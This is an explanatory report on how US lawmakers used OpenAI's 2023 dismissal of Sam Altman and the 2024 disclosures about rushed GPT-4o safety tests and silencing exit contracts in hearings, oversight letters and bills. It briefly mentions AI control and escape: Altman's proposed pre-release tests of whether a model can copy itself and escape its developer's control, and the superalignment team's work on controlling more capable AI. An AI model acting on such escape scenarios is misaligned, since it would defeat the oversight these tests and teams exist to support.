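# How US lawmakers used the OpenAI governance crisis in hearings, letters and bills

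## What happened at OpenAI, and what can lawmakers do about a private company's board?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. From May 2024, departing staff, a former director and the press described hurried safety testing and contracts under which former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Members of Congress and state legislators have cited both episodes in letters, hearings and bills, and have often treated them as one, although the evidence behind them differs. The 2023 crisis was a fight over whether OpenAI's directors could trust and supervise its chief executive, while the 2024 disclosures concerned what employees knew and what they were free to say.

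### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit charity organised in Delaware. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which they did not expect donors to provide. So that March it announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the amount invested for first-round investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

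*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, by the law professors Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces how OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its subsidiaries. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP. As general partner, it ran the partnership's business while the other partners supplied money. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore governed everything beneath it. The directors owed their legal duties to the charitable purpose, and the operating agreement warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

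By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the board's chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four members made a majority, and no shareholder could overrule their decision.

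### The dismissal and the return

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The board said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no example. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

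On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Talks about Altman's return then broke down. Late on Sunday, CNN (2023) reported, Microsoft's chief executive said Altman and Brockman would run a new research group there, while OpenAI appointed a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch, who promised an independent investigation.

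More than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman, according to The Hill's *OpenAI-Sam Altman saga*. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, said publicly that he regretted it. Just after 10 p.m. Pacific time on 21 November (22 November in Washington), OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return.

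OpenAI made Altman's return official on 29 November. In messages to staff published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Bret Taylor named the members of the new board. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would be chair, and the other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

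Independent directors with no financial stake had used the power that the charity's structure was designed to give them, and they still lost. Aprill and two fellow professors point out that employees held interests in a business reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, and that their protest letter might have carried more weight if they had not. The three concluded that Altman seemed to be in charge of the board rather than the other way round.

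### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported the same day that Altman was also rejoining the board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but kept the report itself private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

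According to OpenAI's post on the review, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This finding matters because lawmakers later cited the dismissal as a warning about safety. WilmerHale also found that the board's announcement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons and that the directors acted within their discretion. But it found that they acted hastily, without a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

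There are reasons to be cautious about the review's conclusion. The two directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI's summary doesn't explain what he had done to lose the board's trust. But the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the old board, and their conclusion agrees with Lightcap's memo. It also agrees with Toner, who said in November 2023 that the directors had not been motivated by a wish to slow down OpenAI's work.

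In a letter to Altman dated 8 August 2024 and posted on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website (U.S. Senate, 2024), the lawmakers wrote that the board acted in part out of concern about commercialising advances too early. They relied on a Reuters story with unnamed sources and did not mention WilmerHale's contrary finding. Aprill and colleagues make a similar argument more carefully. They note that OpenAI's charitable purpose was AI that benefits the public, so directors who could not get candid answers from their chief executive could not tell whether he was serving that purpose. On this reading, the complaint was about candour, and safety was one of the subjects on which the directors needed it.

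Testimony from 2026 fits that reading best. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission, and several people from the 2023 crisis gave evidence at the trial. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Toner saying that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati called Altman deceptive at times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but she had wanted him to stay because she feared that the company would fall apart. In the same report, Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication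 with the board, a complaint about both candour and a product. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury rejected Musk's suit the same month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the claim concerned the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict has no bearing on why the board fired Altman.

### The disclosures of 2024

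The second episode began in mid-May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had together led the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. On 17 May, four days after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team.

On the same day, the news site Vox published the terms of the exit agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. The passage reproduced in Willison (2024) describes a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI had promised its staff an anonymous whistleblower hotline two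 months earlier, when it announced the WilmerHale findings, but people who left in those months still faced the old contract.

Altman replied the next day in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* gives the same account. The provision could still have kept former employees quiet, even if OpenAI never enforced it.

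By 23 May the company was writing to former employees to say that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the clause. Participants in *OpenAI fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, speculated about whether everyone had received the message, since people still bound by the clause could not say so. On 31 July OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, which settles the question if the company's account is accurate.

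At the end of May, Toner publicly accused Altman of withholding information from the board and misrepresenting what was happening at the company. Hers is the only 2024 disclosure directly relevant to his dismissal.

On 4 June a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was dangerous but legal, an argument that recurs in later bills. The New York Times reported the same day that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search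 engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft had first denied this.

On 1 July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint they had filed there. Their letter relied on existing law, and nothing in it depended on AI being dangerous. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by making no exception for reports to the SEC in their non-disparagement clauses, requiring staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and making them waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

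The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. A day earlier, it had reported that OpenAI's safety team rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Senator Grassley, who has long taken an interest in whistleblowers, drew on both articles when he wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024).

### Who can compel an answer

Congress cannot appoint or remove a director of a Delaware charity. According to Aprill and colleagues, policing such a charity falls first to Delaware's attorney general, though the state is "remarkably hands-off". California's attorney general may have authority over assets held there, and a court might hear a case brought by an ousted director. The Internal Revenue Service can check that the charity still serves a valid exempt purpose, which need not be the original one. OpenAI dealt with both attorneys general when it reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI's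 *Our structure* says that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business and appoints the business's board.

What federal lawmakers can do is ask questions, compel answers and change the law.

| Tool | Who can use it | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight letter | Any member, alone or with others | Nothing, by itself |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee, usually on its chair's decision | Nothing, if the witness comes by invitation |
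| Sworn testimony | A committee that puts its witness under oath | The law against perjury |
| Subpoena | A committee, under its own rules | Contempt proceedings or a court order |
| Bill | Any member can introduce one | Nothing until it becomes law and takes effect |

Each chamber of Congress has the power to issue subpoenas and delegates it to its committees, which the majority party controls. Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone. Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. A ranking member can therefore sometimes block a subpoena but cannot issue one, and a senator writing on personal letterhead has no committee power to compel a reply.

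Grassley's letter is a good example. His staff had spoken with OpenAI's twice in July and requested records. He asked three questions, set a deadline of 15 August, and signed as ranking member of the Budget Committee. If Altman had ignored the letter, Grassley could have done little more than complain in public or try to persuade the majority to act. The House Oversight Committee (2026) sent Altman a letter on 8 May 2026, signed by its chairman, James Comer. He asked for a briefing and for documents on conflicts of interest going back to 2015, and cited the committee's authority under House rules to investigate "any matter" at "any time". This was also only a request, but Comer could follow it with a subpoena, so a company's lawyers will take it more seriously.

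Hearings, too, are less compulsory than they look. Most witnesses come by invitation, and an executive who doesn't want to appear can often negotiate. The oath also adds less than it seems to, since lying to a committee's investigation can be a crime without it. Sworn testimony is useful because it creates a record of direct questions and answers, with a penalty for false answers.

State legislators also hold hearings and pass bills. In one respect they are closer to the matter than Congress, because Delaware law governs the composition and internal affairs of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

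### When an event advances a bill

Sponsors like to link their bills to scandals, but a bill that follows a scandal may not have been caused by it. Four checks help to determine whether it was.

1. The bill's sponsors, or the official analyses that legislative staff write, name the event. A journalist's remark that a bill "comes after" the OpenAI turmoil is not enough.
2. A provision answers a defect that the event exposed. For the exit agreements that could be a ban on contracts that silence staff. For the 2023 crisis it would have to concern the board itself: what a chief executive must tell directors, say, or how a charity keeps control of a company whose staff can threaten to walk out.
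3. The proposal came after the event. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework for licensing AI developers in September 2023, two months before the dismissal, so the dismissal cannot have inspired it. It might still have won the framework new support.
4. No other cause explains the proposal as well. This is the hardest to satisfy. Grassley traces his own campaign against restrictive non-disclosure agreements back more than a decade, and Warren's U.S. Senate letter lists earlier whistleblower bills on COVID-19 spending, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC. Both would probably have favoured protection for AI whistleblowers in any case. The stronger sign of OpenAI's influence would be a clause that covers dangers which are not yet illegal, as the June letter had asked.

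What prompted a bill and how far it got are separate questions. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but most go no further and lapse when the two-year Congress ends. A bill that passes one chamber becomes law only if the other chamber passes the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. States follow a similar process, with a governor in the president's place. Even a signed law may not be in force yet, since legislatures often set a later starting date, and employees can't rely on it until then.

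## How did Congress respond when the board dismissed Altman?

Congress did very little. Most of the senators who led on AI would not comment on the dismissal, and no committee appears to have held a hearing on it in the following weeks. Many of these senators knew Altman. He had testified before them six months earlier, and it had gone very well for him.

### Altman's testimony of May 2023

Altman testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. The other witnesses, also under oath, were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the AI industry.

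Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, shows Altman repeatedly asking for regulation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by outside experts and tests that a model must pass before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him on where to set the licensing threshold, Altman suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

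Altman told the senators that before releasing any system, OpenAI tested it extensively and brought in outside experts to review and audit it. He said the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4. Disclosures in 2024 reported an unapproved trial in India and hurried tests of GPT-4o, which gave lawmakers reason to doubt his assurances.

Kennedy also asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman replied that his pay was enough for health insurance and that he had "no equity in OpenAI". Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Hawley returned to Altman's answer in 2024. The answer covered only shares in OpenAI, and Kennedy did not ask about Altman's stakes in other companies that might do business with it. The House Oversight Committee asked about that kind of conflict of interest in May 2026.

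The senators welcomed a chief executive who wanted rules. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing "historic" and could not recall when large companies had last come to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Cory Booker of New Jersey called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain why OpenAI was a nonprofit, then cut the answer short for lack of time. No senator asked who sat on the nonprofit's board or what the directors could do if they lost trust in the chief executive.

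Politico's *Altman’s OpenAI ouster leaves D.C. asking* later described lawmakers as praising Altman's "genuine and authentic" desire to help write AI rules. Blumenthal used that phrase at the end of the hearing to describe the industry's willingness to take part, not just Altman's.

The senators liked Altman but did not all agree with his plan for a new agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientists. Montgomery didn't think a new agency was needed. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

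Altman also met lawmakers in private. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, its managing director, Sarah West, thought the "chummy" hearing showed how effective intimate events such as his private dinner with lawmakers had been. In September he attended the first AI forum that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held for his colleagues, and in November OpenAI hired the firm DLA Piper to lobby for it, Axios reported. On the day Altman lost his job, The Washington Times (2023) described him as the face of the generative AI boom.

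### The reaction in November

By Tuesday 21 November, with Altman's return still uncertain, Politico had asked the leading AI legislators about the crisis. Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds ran the Senate's main bipartisan effort on AI. Spokespeople for Schumer and Heinrich did not respond, and Young's declined to comment. Blumenthal's spokesperson did not respond and Hawley's declined to comment, although the two senators had published their licensing framework only two months before.

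Only Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, commented. He said that Altman's willingness to work with policymakers had been "extremely helpful" and that he was confident it would continue. In the statement Politico printed, he did not say whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that he saw more need than ever for Congress to set "some rules of the road" for the risks of AI. He had already wanted such rules, and he did not say what they should require of a company's board.

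Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, went further. On 27 November, five days after the deal for Altman's return, he told CNBC that "OpenAI's board should tell us what the concerns were". The Daily Wire (2023) reported that he might join colleagues in a letter demanding more transparency, or hold a hearing. He also favoured a federal agency that could license AI where appropriate.

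No letter from Khanna about the dismissal has turned up, and no record of a House hearing on it, so it seems that neither followed. As a Democrat in a Republican-controlled House, Khanna could not have called a committee hearing on his own, because members of the minority party cannot convene one. The Next Web noted this limit in 2026 when it reported that Casar, Ramirez and other House Democrats, including Khanna, had asked the Speaker for hearings at which AI chief executives would answer under oath. That request concerned breaches unrelated to the 2023 crisis.

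Khanna could, however, have sent a letter without anyone's permission. He may have cared more about the wealth gap that AI might widen, which he called "the bigger issue" in the same interview. His question also assumed, without confirmation, that safety was behind the dismissal. He connected the dismissal with a reported OpenAI breakthrough called Q* and wanted to know what the "safety concerns" were, but the board had not publicly claimed any, and the company's chief operating officer had told staff that safety was not the reason.

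Ben Schreckinger predicted in *Washington watches as West Coast nerds fight for future of AI* (2023) that Altman would face "a little less deference, and a few more pointed questions" on his next tour of Washington. According to Fortune (2025), Altman did not testify to Congress again until 8 May 2025, nearly eighteen months after the board dismissed him, at a hearing about how to stay ahead of China.

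### What lesson should Congress have drawn?

Warner and Khanna both thought that companies needed outside rules, as did several commentators, including some on the right. Fox News quoted two of these commentators. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, wrote that AI companies could no longer be "trusted to police themselves". Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, compared the situation to leaving the nuclear arsenal with "a few highly ideological tech bros".

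European lawmakers drew the same lesson while negotiating the EU's AI Act (Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023)). The crisis could help or hurt that draft law, whereas Congress had hearings, forums and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which was an outline.

In the Fox News article, Phil Siegel, who runs a nonprofit that simulates responses to disasters, came close to stating the problem with this lesson. He found OpenAI's lack of a process for investigating its chief executive alarming, and hoped investors would insist on a larger and more professional board. But he was not sure "you can regulate that", since OpenAI would have passed most regulatory hurdles anyone could imagine. A licence for powerful models, which Khanna wanted and Altman had proposed, would have put a public check on OpenAI's products, but would not by itself have settled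 who should run the company or what its chief executive owed the directors.

The journalist Karen Hao took a different view of what had gone wrong. In an interview recorded on 22 November and published in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), she said that a tiny group behind closed doors had been able to change the direction of AI, while nearly everyone else had no say. She argued that lawmakers and officials were making this worse by relying so heavily on the companies, especially OpenAI, for advice about regulation, and that they should spend more time with workers, small businesses and the people AI might harm. Her argument doesn't depend on which side was right about Altman.

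Others, none of them members of Congress, thought the directors deserved the scrutiny. Schreckinger described most of the board as sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Zach Graves, who directed the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expected more scrutiny of the movement "from both sides of the aisle". He added that warnings about catastrophe would lose credibility in Washington if the board had little to back up its decision, and gain credibility if it had acted on real safety concerns. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought that Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, might prompt calls for stricter regulation, since Shear had put the chance of AI "doom" at between 5 and 50 percent. Shear left the job within days.

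No lawmaker seems to have argued on the record that the crisis was a private matter. Samuel Mangold-Lenett, an editor at the conservative magazine The Federalist, told Fox News that businesses have leadership struggles all the time and that regulation would slow American companies while China pressed on. The closest anyone in Congress came to this view was an unnamed Democratic staffer, who told Axios that the office based its policy on what AI companies make and that a change of leadership would not change that policy.

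For a few days, while Altman and most of his staff seemed likely to join Microsoft, the crisis also looked like a competition problem. Steve Weber, a professor at Berkeley, called the prospect a "de facto acquisition", and Kaushik expected antitrust advocates in Congress to object that no regulator had reviewed it. Altman's return to OpenAI removed the immediate reason to object.

### Why so little oversight?

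The board's silence is the explanation best supported by evidence from the time. Without knowing why the board had dismissed Altman, a senator who took sides could have looked foolish within days. On 23 November, the Associated Press' *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023) still called the dismissal "mostly unexplained". Hao, who had just reported on the crisis from interviews with ten current and former employees, also said she had no idea why the board had acted.

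The board's silence was a reason to ask questions, since oversight letters exist to get missing information, and Khanna cited that silence when he demanded an explanation. A more plausible explanation for lawmakers not asking is that they expected someone else to find out what had happened. Shear had promised an investigation within 30 days, and in December the new board hired WilmerHale. The timing of later letters also suggests that an account from a director made a difference. When Massachusetts Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan recounted the dismissal in August 2024, they quoted the charge that Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented events at the company. Toner had made that charge publicly less than three months before.

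The speed of the reversal explains less. Within five days, on the day before Thanksgiving, Altman had a deal to return. Schreckinger noted that the news arrived in a "pre-holiday lull", with insiders "staying mum". That may well be why so few offices answered Politico, but it can't explain Congress's response in December or the following spring. Altman's return also doesn't seem to have settled the matter for good, because in May 2026 the House Oversight Committee was still citing his dismissal and how little the old directors had known about his personal investments (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*).

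Congress may have held back because it depended on Altman. Axios wrote that his removal should remind lawmakers not to rely "too much on one person" to understand AI, as some of them had readily done at the May hearing. Rounds's statement is also consistent with this explanation. Such reliance was risky because Altman's recommendations changed. In 2023 he asked for licensing. By 2025 he was warning against regulation that would slow American companies down, and in June 2026, according to The Next Web, he told Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. The next month he backed legislation to slow AI development (Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026)).

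Still, it is hard to prove from their silence that lawmakers depended on Altman, and some evidence suggests they didn't. The staffer who spoke to Axios said that another company would "become the poster child" and that the work would go on without Altman. Axios also found offices that disliked his talk of existential threats or suspected that licensing would shut out smaller competitors. If Congress had been protecting its favourite witness, more senators might have joined Rounds in defending him.

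The staffer's explanation, that Congress makes policy about products, probably accounts for more of the inaction after November. It comes from one anonymous source, but it fits how Warner and Khanna moved from the dispute over Altman's honesty to general rules for AI. It also fits the Senate, where Democrats held the majority and had the power to act. Blumenthal had said in May that his first hearing would not be the last, and he could have invited Altman or the departing directors without a subpoena. The board had just accused Altman, the Senate's best-known AI witness, of a lack of candour towards it, though not towards Congress. There is no public sign that any senator who had heard him under oath asked that autumn whether the accusation affected what he had told them.

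## What did the oversight letters of 2024 ask, and what did OpenAI answer?

Congress had asked OpenAI almost nothing after the board dismissed Altman. The following summer, between 22 July and 8 August 2024, eight members sent him three letters with twenty numbered questions. Most of the questions were about how OpenAI tested its models and whether its staff were free to complain. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered the first letter on 31 July. No formal answer to the other two appears to be public. OpenAI had already promised or conceded most of what Kwon offered the senators, and some of his assurances covered less than they seemed to.

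### The rushed tests

The lawmakers wrote soon after a Washington Post report of 12 July on GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had released in May. According to the Post, managers went ahead with the launch although employees worried about the schedule, and the safety team sped through its tests for catastrophic harm to meet the date. OpenAI defines such harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death or severe injury of many people. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a later Post article, reports that an OpenAI representative told the Post the company had "squeezed" the testing into a week. A former employee called the safety work "rushed and not very solid".

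OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, since a week might be enough for a well-prepared set of tests, and none of the lawmakers who wrote to Altman alleged that GPT-4o had caused a catastrophe. But it was worrying that OpenAI had chosen a launch date and then fitted the tests to it, when Altman had assured the Senate a year earlier that the company spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4.

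In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI companies had also given the Biden administration voluntary commitments on safety and security, which the Post judged the hurried launch to have undermined. Congress had set no legal standard for such tests. An executive order required companies to share test results for the most powerful models, but the administration otherwise relied largely on the companies' word, as ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) explained. A senator who thought a week of testing was too short could therefore do little more than complain that OpenAI had broken a promise.

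### What the lawmakers wanted to know

| Letter | Answer due | Main demands | Evidence cited | Mentions the dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July: Senators Schatz, Luján, Welch and Warner (Democrats) and King (independent) | 13 August | 12 questions on computing power for safety, contracts and share sales, protection against theft, outside and government testing, monitoring after release | Reports in the New York Times, Vox, the Washington Post and other outlets | No |
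| 1 August: Senator Grassley (Republican) | 15 August | 3 questions on revised contracts, staff requests to speak to federal authorities, and SEC investigations | The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, the June open letter, two Washington Post reports | No |
| 8 August: Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (Democrats) | 22 August | 5 questions in many parts on the staff hotline, the handbook, notices to former staff, safety reviews and Altman's conflicts of interest | Press reports, the letter to the SEC, Kwon's reply to the Schatz group | Yes |

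Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues wrote first and asked about the most subjects. One of the four was Mark Warner, who had called for "rules of the road" during the 2023 crisis. Their letter includes some sharp questions (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, so the senators asked whether OpenAI did the same. They also asked how large a safety risk would have to become before OpenAI's monitoring was highly likely to catch it. This is more useful than asking whether the company knew of any misuse, because a company that hardly looks can truthfully report that it has found very little. Other questions could be answered with a simple yes, such as whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release.

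The senators came closest to mentioning the 2023 crisis when they wrote that public trust depended partly on the "integrity of the company's governance structure and safety testing". Someone who remembered the previous November might read that as a reference to the chief executive's dismissal. Their only question about governance was whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in it, for instance on its new safety and security committee. They did not ask what the nonprofit's directors could do if they lost confidence in the chief executive again.

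Grassley focused only on OpenAI's contracts. Whistleblowers had given his office their letter to the SEC, and in July the office shared it with the Associated Press, along with a statement that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements "must change". ABC News carried the story as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley made his demands public three days after his staff asked OpenAI for records a second time.

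Grassley wrote that Congress needed to oversee OpenAI's "safety protocols and NDAs", and he described the hurried GPT-4o tests, but none of his three questions was about a safety protocol. He asked for the revised contracts, the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that period. The second question concerned the central allegation in the whistleblowers' complaint, that staff needed the company's consent before talking to the government. A number would have been hard to interpret, because zero requests could mean that nobody had a concern, that people went to the authorities without asking, or that they were too frightened to ask.

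Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan wrote last, after reading Kwon's reply to the Schatz group, and four of their five questions draw on it. Kwon had mentioned a hotline for staff, so they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. He had also described protections in the employee handbook, so they asked for every version since January 2022 and whether the handbook or the employment contract would govern if the two conflicted. This matters because the handbook's protections are of limited use to someone who has signed a contract that forbids her to speak. They also requested a flowchart showing who could veto a product's release and who could overrule the veto.

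All three letters reached the press as exclusives, two in the Washington Post and one in The Verge. None was a subpoena, so most of the pressure behind them came from publicity.

### The dismissal in Warren and Trahan's letter

Only Warren and Trahan recounted Altman's dismissal. Their U.S. Senate letter presents it as one example of profit overriding safety, between the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India and the employees' open letter. They wrote that the board had removed him partly because of "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences".

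They took this from the Reuters story with unnamed sources and left out the law firm WilmerHale's contrary finding. They could distrust a review that the new board had commissioned, but they should have mentioned it. OpenAI had published the finding on 8 March 2024, five months before they wrote, and their footnotes cite two newspaper articles from that day about Altman's return to the board.

OpenAI's published summary also gives a motive that fits badly with theirs. WilmerHale found that the old directors expected the dismissal to "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. That sounds like a board that could not work with its manager, although the phrase is vague enough to mean many other things.

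The directors' own words give the claim little direct support either. Warren and Trahan quoted the board's complaint about candour and Toner's charge of May 2024, which they attributed to "board members" in the plural. A director can think that the chief executive is misleading her without thinking that he is selling products too early, so the quotations only appear to confirm the Reuters claim when set beside it. Warren and Trahan could instead have used statements already on the record to connect candour to safety, as Aprill and colleagues do, without relying on anonymous sources.

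The claim then spread without attribution to its source, unnamed people who spoke to Reuters during the crisis. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported that the lawmakers "recalled" a dismissal that resulted in part from the board's concerns about commercialisation, and Warren's office reposted that passage on her website.

In their fifth question, Warren and Trahan asked about the audit committee and new conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI had reportedly created after Altman returned. They requested the policy and a list of the committee's investigations into him. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell investments or stay out of particular decisions. They didn't ask about the dismissal itself, including what Altman had withheld from the board, and they didn't request the full WilmerHale report.

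They had better evidence for this question than for their account of the dismissal. Citing the Wall Street Journal, they valued Altman's investments at $2.8 billion or more and noted that he controlled 7.6% of the discussion site Reddit. When OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's share price rose 10.5%, adding $69 million to the value of his stake. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.

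The lawmakers argued from this that Altman might have a stronger incentive to release products quickly, regardless of safety concerns. They did not explain that step, and I expect readers to find it the least convincing.

A stake in Reddit gives Altman a reason to want OpenAI to buy Reddit's data on terms generous to Reddit, but much less reason to shorten a safety test. Such a conflict is mainly a problem for the charity whose resources he may be spending.

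Later reporting tied Altman's investments to his dismissal more closely than Warren and Trahan had. In an April 2026 article that the House Oversight Committee quoted, the Wall Street Journal reported that the former directors could not tell how Altman might benefit from OpenAI's deals. If that is right, the lawmakers' fifth question came closer to the board's grievance than anything they wrote about commercialisation.

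### Kwon's reply to the Schatz group

Kwon answered nearly two weeks before the deadline. He told the senators that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 external experts to assess GPT-4o's risks. This was relevant to their question about independent testing but did not address the complaint about the schedule, because outside experts can study early versions of a model for months while the final tests for catastrophic harm still get only a week.

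The senators first asked about computing power, which AI researchers need in large amounts and compete for inside their own companies. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team no longer existed when the senators wrote. They cited a May 2024 Fortune report that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment, and asked whether the company still planned to do so.

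Kwon replied that OpenAI continued to uphold its computing power pledge, but he described the purpose more broadly. He said the computing power was for "AI safety" over "a multi-year period", and that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman made the same point on X the next day, in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says "Dedicated" To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduced.

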